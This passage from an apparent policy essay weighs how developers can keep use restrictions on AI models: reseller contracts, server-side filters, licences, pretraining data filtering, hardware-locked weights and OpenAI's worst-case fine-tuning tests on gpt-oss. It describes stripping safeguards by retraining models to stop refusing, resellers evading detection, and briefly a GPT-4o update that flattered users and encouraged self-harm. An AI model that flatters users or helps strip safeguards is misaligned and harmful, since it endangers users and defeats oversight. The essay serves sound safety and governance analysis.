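The further a breach is from the developer, the less the developer's contract helps. The software company has the clearest right to act against the clinic, but it would lose a customer by doing so and may never check for a breach. The developer could suspend the reseller, but this would cut off hundreds of innocent businesses to stop one clinic. A better contract would require every intermediary to attach a separate code to each customer's requests, so that the developer could suspend the clinic alone. The contract could also forbid resale without the developer's consent, as arms exporters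 do when buyers want to pass weapons on to others.

When a model is supplied to other companies, filters enforce restrictions more reliably than contractual promises do. Filters that run on the same servers as the model check every request, no matter who sends it or how many companies it has passed through. This works only while the model stays on servers that the developer or a trusted partner controls. If a reseller runs its own copy, the developer depends on the reseller to keep the filters on.

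Some resale is illicit from the start. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models.

Resale defeats an identity check because the person using the model is not the person the developer checked. The developer may still be able to detect resale from usage logs. If a small accountancy firm's account is busy all night, in six languages, with unrelated tasks, other people are probably using it. But a cautious reseller will spread its customers over many accounts so that each looks like it belongs to an ordinary office.

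Suspension then has to be fast enough to make resale unprofitable. Suppose each new account costs a reseller $200 in fees and false papers, and earns it $50 a day. The reseller makes $500 on an account that the developer takes two weeks to close, but loses $50 on one closed in three days. If resale stopped, some of the reseller's customers would switch to open models, which no supplier can cut off.

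### What sight and withdrawal cost

Despite these gaps, a host has powers that arms exporters rarely have. Bulgaria could not track its mortar rounds to Darfur or stop anyone from firing them. If an unauthorized user gained access to Heron 2, its developer could see the requests as they arrived and close the account the same day, without sending an inspector or asking the customer's permission.

This monitoring reduces customers' privacy. A hospital that used Heron 2 to write discharge letters would send its patients' records to a company that might store them, and a thief who broke into the company's logs could read them. The hospital could ask the developer to delete everything after 30 days, which would protect patients but make it hard for the developer to spot misuse spread over three months. Keeping only the flagged conversations would be a reasonable compromise, although the developer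 would still delete the evidence of misuse made up of requests that each looked harmless. An intelligence agency is unlikely to accept even that, so some of the most dangerous uses may lack the strongest controls.

Customers also come to depend on the supplier. Wei and Shu describe how a company can shape an army's decisions without bad intent, by building restrictions into a model, changing the version or withdrawing the service. The company may also hold the only records that explain why a model refused a request, and over time officers may come to expect only what the product allows. Wei and Shu want the state to own the software that assigns tasks to models, keeps the logs and controls who approves an action, so that it can replace one company's model with another's. They haven't tested this design, but they suggest a useful question for any buyer: could its work continue if a supplier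 changed its policy or withdrew?

Whether a hospital could cope with a suspension depends on how well it had prepared. The approval for its letters covers one version of one model, so if the developer suspended the service overnight, the hospital couldn't safely switch to an untested rival the next day. It would need a second model that had already passed the same tests, or enough staff to write the letters by hand. The contract could also allow immediate suspension in an emergency, such as a successful jailbreak or a stolen login, but require several months' notice for a change of policy.

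A customer that can easily replace its supplier also has less reason to accept the supplier's conditions. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them had raised such concerns.

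## Can restrictions follow a model whose weights are published?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't log or filter how people use their downloaded copies, or stop them by closing their accounts. Suppose the developer of Heron 2 posts the weights on Hugging Face, a website where people share models, and 100,000 people download them in a week. A researcher then finds that the model gives serious help with attacks on hospital networks. The developer can take the weights off the site, but the 100,000 copies will still work, and their owners can pass them on.

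*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, which people have been downloading more than three million times a month.

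Anyone with the weights can also easily remove the safeguards by leaving out the filter and training the model not to refuse. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models with disabled safeguards already exist. Some models have few safeguards to disable. When British and American testers examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July 2026, its safeguards didn't stop it from helping them develop attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

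Conditions of use can therefore continue to apply after publication only if the developer attaches them to the model file. The developer can try this by adding a licence, changing what the model knows, or encrypting the weights so that they run only on certain chips.

### A licence that has to be copied

Most open-source licences let people use software for any purpose. Some AI licences add behavioural-use restrictions, which forbid uses such as surveillance or producing misinformation. The best-known are the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). These licences commonly require anyone who builds on the model to include the same terms, even if their own code has a different licence. They work like the flow-down clauses in supply contracts, except that the developer usually doesn't know who the next holder is.

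Suppose Heron 2's licence forbids surveillance. A start-up builds a photo-sorting program on the model and publishes it under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use as long as people keep the copyright notice. A foreign police force that downloads the program sees only the MIT licence and may never learn about the ban on surveillance.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured how often terms disappear like this. They selected 9,112 popular models from about 1.6 million on Hugging Face and searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for software that loads them. They found it in 136,375 repositories (project folders). They could compare licences for 362,424 links between a model and a repository, and 35.5% of these broke the model's licence. In 85% of the violations, a permissive licence had replaced an AI-specific one. Only 0.4% of repositories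 that used a model with an AI-specific licence kept a licence of that kind.

The study compared licences and didn't look at what people did with the software, so these figures don't measure misuse. The 35.5% also depends on how the researchers judged compatibility. When they used a European Union table that leaves out AI-specific terms, they found violations in only 3.2% of cases. Many of the repositories probably don't contain the weights, only a line of code that fetches them from Hugging Face, where the original licence still appears. A court might not consider that a breach. The study does show fairly well that the person who ends up using the program is unlikely to see the restriction.

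Carelessness seems to explain much of this. Jewitt and colleagues found that a different choice of licence would have fixed 86.4% of the conflicts between models and repositories. A follow-up, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), examined permissive licences, which require little more than keeping the licence text and a notice. Of the models labelled with such a licence, 95.8% lacked the full text. Even when a model included the required text and notice, only 5.75% of the applications built on it kept the notice. Programmers who so rarely copy a harmless notice are unlikely to copy a list of forbidden uses reliably.

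Even people who know the terms may ignore them. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had used an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, to build a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the use was unauthorised. Meta had no account it could close to cut off the researchers' access. The tool became known because the researchers had described it in an academic paper.

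Courts can enforce some licence conditions. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that the author of free model-railway software could use copyright law against a company that had copied it without the required notices. A developer could try the same argument against a company that sold a product based on Heron 2 without including its licence terms, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, because an automatic process produces them. The threat of a lawsuit can deter a company with customers and money, but it would do little to deter a foreign army or an anonymous criminal.

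Licences therefore work best on holders that have good reasons to comply, as Germany did with the Swiss ammunition, so they are worth having for ordinary commercial uses. A hospital's lawyers, for example, will probably read Heron 2's licence before the hospital installs it. For severe harms, the developer needs a restriction that works on people who don't intend to respect it.

### Leaving knowledge out

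A change to the weights goes wherever the file goes. The difficulty is making one that others can't easily reverse. Teams that design protections against hostile retraining often report that their models withstand thousands of examples. But when other researchers attack the same protections, Casper and colleagues write, the best ones last only several hundred training steps. (In each step, the computer adjusts the weights slightly after processing a batch of text.)

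Most of these protections are added after the model has learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the model from learning it. They trained several models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text, after filtering out documents related to biological threats. A program first searched each document for listed words such as "pathogen" and let through the roughly 90% that contained fewer than two. A small language model then read the rest and decided which to remove. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this second stage and removed every document with two or more listed words. The two-stage filter took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

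The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed topics, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by retraining the models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtering withstood this and proved more than ten times as durable as the protections that other teams had added after training.

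Filtering also protected against accidental damage to safeguards. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, protections added after training quickly stopped working, but the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that filtering had kept out. Without filtering, even an honest user, such as a hospital retraining Heron 2 on its old discharge letters, could weaken a safeguard without noticing.

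Ten thousand steps is not a high barrier in itself. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The difficulty of getting the right text may be better protection. Another team spent more than $200,000 producing the documents and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used, and those were fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. An attacker would need the truly dangerous material and probably an expert to collect it, though nobody knows how much would be enough.

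The experiment has other limits. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The tests used multiple-choice questions, not laboratory work. Filtering also didn't help when the prompt included a relevant passage, because the models could use it to answer correctly. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can find such a passage could also read it himself, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring if the attacker has many papers he can't understand.

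In a newer study, *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical text it took to retrain each model to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model did.

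| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens | 390,000 tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2.09 million | 20 |

Encouragingly, suppression worked better on larger models, whereas filtering alone didn't. But two million tokens, perhaps 15 to 20 books, is only about 0.01% of the largest model's training text. The two-million figure can't be compared directly with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which measured whether a model answers particular questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicts medical text. All of these models are very small by current standards, so it is unclear whether the trend would continue to a model the size of Kimi K3.

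Removing knowledge also makes a model less useful for legitimate work. Glarou and Jaggi's models got somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine, though much less so than at medicine itself. A model with no knowledge of dangerous viruses would serve a vaccine laboratory poorly. Deciding what to remove is even harder in computer security, where the people who repair flaws need much the same knowledge as the people who exploit them. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate defensive from offensive knowledge.

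### What Moonshot took out

Moonshot has tried this on a model near the frontier. In October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3, and said it planned to publish the weights by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that, amid growing fears of AI-powered hacking, the company had reduced the model's offensive abilities by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test on exploiting real software flaws.

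| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. That may not slow an attacker much, because most targets have more than one flaw. If the model failed to exploit any one flaw at these same rates, and a target had three flaws it could attack independently, its chance of exploiting at least one would fall from 99.9% to 99.3%.

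One reason for the small effect may be that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. If it removed material only from the new training data, the model would have kept what K3 already knew. General improvements in programming probably also carried over to hacking, and no choice of documents to remove would have prevented that, because a model that can find out why a program crashes has much of the skill needed to exploit the crash.

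The 81% score is for the model as Moonshot released it, so it is only a starting point for estimating the risk. Testing how much retraining it takes to get back to 90.5% would show whether the cuts are a serious obstacle or only a brief delay. Still, Moonshot gave up some performance for safety on a model it was about to publish, and it disclosed the higher score, without which readers couldn't tell how much the cuts had achieved.

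### Weights that run only on approved chips

The developer could also encrypt Heron 2's weights before distributing them. An approved chip would hold the key in a protected area, where the owner couldn't read it. When someone started the model, the chip would check that the file was genuine and that its own software was unaltered, then decrypt the weights inside the protected area. The owner would see the model's answers but not its weights. As with the altered rocket launchers that the United States reportedly gave Ukraine, the limit would be built into the equipment.

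Such a scheme would suit some customers very well. A hospital could run Heron 2 in its own building without sending patients' records to the developer, and the developer could keep the filter on and prevent retraining. The developer could also make the key expire after a year, so that the hospital would need a new one and the approver could review how the hospital had used the model.

Hardware locking is a long way from common use with large models. Software companies already tie some programs to secure hardware, but Casper and colleagues think the infrastructure for open models would be difficult to build and the special chips might cost too much for smaller developers. They expect hardware locking to help with safety in niche applications at best. A related method, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. The developer could publish an encrypted model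 that accepts only inputs the developer has encrypted. In practice, this works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 is tens of thousands of times larger.

A third option is to publish most of the model and keep a few layers on the developer's servers. The two parts then have to exchange data constantly, which slows the model down. If the missing part is small, attackers can often reconstruct it.

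A chip can check a key, a date or the identity of a machine, but it can't check what the model is being used for. A dishonest employee at the hospital could still ask the model for help with an attack, and the filter might miss it. The protection for the weights could also fail completely after one mistake. If a thief extracted a readable copy from a single chip and posted it online, every copy made from it would be free of the restrictions.

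Casper and colleagues point out that none of these schemes is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users can't run the full model independently. Users also can't study its internals or adapt it freely, which are among the main reasons to publish weights. A hardware-locked Heron 2 would be closer to hosted access with the server on the customer's premises. A developer shouldn't describe such a release as open, though it could be a good product.

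### Testing the version that others could make

If approvers can't rely on restrictions on a published model, they have to judge what people could turn it into. OpenAI tried to do this before it released gpt-oss-120b. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous assessment has to cover a reasonable range of changes that a malicious party could feasibly make.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. The OpenAI team first defined the attacker as a group with technical skill, good equipment, its own relevant data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This group could retrain gpt-oss heavily but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch. The team then played the attacker, using OpenAI's best training methods.

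The researchers made one version of the model that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. From that version they trained one specialised for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for hacking, with 264 practice puzzles. They compared both with OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had placed below its High threshold. They also compared the biology version with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

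The biology version improved a lot on some tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse than o3 on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was generally the best of the open models, but on most tests another open model already scored about as well as the original gpt-oss. The extra training hardly helped with hacking. Every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless the testers gave it hints, mostly because the models managed their time badly, had trouble using their tools and stopped too early.

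OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model didn't reach the High threshold in either field, and the company released the original model. That decision is close to the general approval described at the start, because it relies on tests with the safeguards off and after hostile retraining. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported such tests before release.

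Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. They had little training data for some skills and none on newly discovered software flaws, and their tools were simple. They didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, which might have helped more than the extra practice did. They also didn't retrain the rival open models, so they underestimated the worst that people could already do with those models.

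The comparison with o3 also overstates what criminals can already get. It used a version of o3 that didn't refuse biology questions, as a stand-in for what an attacker could get from the public version with jailbreaks. But o3's host could notice the jailbreaks and close the account, which nobody can do with gpt-oss. Two models can therefore have the same score even though one is much more useful to a criminal.

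In the same study, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as the similar o4-mini, even though OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology-related text in gpt-oss's training data and made no such reduction for o4-mini. This filtering was much weaker than that of O'Brien and colleagues, and a model can learn a fact from the copies that remain. A developer that reports having "filtered the data" should therefore also report how much was left and how well the model still performed on the filtered subject.

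A worst-case test result can also become outdated. Tools that didn't exist in August 2025 now work with the same gpt-oss file. Better supporting software might also fix some of the failures in the hacking tests, such as poor time management, as it did for the weaker models in Booz Allen's ranking. OpenAI could repeat its tests every year, but if gpt-oss crossed the High threshold in a later test, the company could only warn people.

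### How much does one more open model add?

Supporters of open weights can reply that a strict worst-case test leaves out the benefits of publication. Outside researchers can examine an open model directly instead of asking a company for access. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1, which let independent safety researchers study a model close to the frontier. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could test their claims.

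Open weights also help customers who fear depending on one supplier. Because nobody can recall the file, a hospital with its own copy of Heron 2, version 2.0, can keep using exactly the version its testers approved, even if the developer goes bankrupt, changes its policy or prefers to sell version 3. Competition from free models also holds down the price of hosted ones.

Defenders also benefit from open weights. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. An investigator may not want to send stolen passwords and internal records to another company, and a hosted model's filter might wrongly flag her questions about the attack as malicious. But attackers have the same access, and some used open models in this autumn's wave of AI-assisted attacks.

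A more specific argument is that a new model should be judged by how much it adds to the danger from models already available. If criminals can download an equally capable model, withholding Heron 2 protects nobody and deprives honest users of it. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases, because it would have few ways to intervene once the weights were published.

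The reasoning is sound, but the answer depends on which model is used for comparison. On Moonshot's test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 48 points above K3 and about five points below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. A reviewer would therefore see a large new danger when comparing it with K3, but almost none when comparing it with the DeepSeek model. The second comparison seems right if criminals can use the DeepSeek model as easily. It also makes some sense of Moonshot's cuts, since the version without them would have scored higher than the DeepSeek model.

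The comparison can also justify many small increases in risk. If each new model is allowed to be 5% more dangerous than the best one already available, 15 releases can double the danger without any of them looking reckless. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

Open-weight models have improved quickly, although in July 2026 the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. GLM-5.2, the best open model in June, had averaged step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems without help once given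 access to the network.

The Decoder reports that AISI puts open models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months in early 2025. If that gap holds, an open model as capable as GPT-6 Astra was in September 2026 would appear between January and April 2027. OpenAI's conditions on Astra would then no longer keep those abilities from people it hasn't vetted, but the conditions would have given defenders several months to repair the flaws such a model can find.

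For ordinary harms, comparing a model with its available rivals seems a reasonable way to decide whether to approve its release. A model that writes slightly better spam adds little to what spammers already have. For mass-casualty weapons or attacks on hospitals, the approver also needs a limit that doesn't rise with each release, because otherwise the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone.

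A developer can at least gather more evidence before it publishes the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend staged deployment, starting with limited access and widening it while watching for unexpected uses. The developer of Heron 2 could offer hosted access for six months, with few restrictions for vetted testers, and see what people try to do with the model. If someone discovered in the fifth month how to make it attack hospitals, the developer could decide not to publish the weights.
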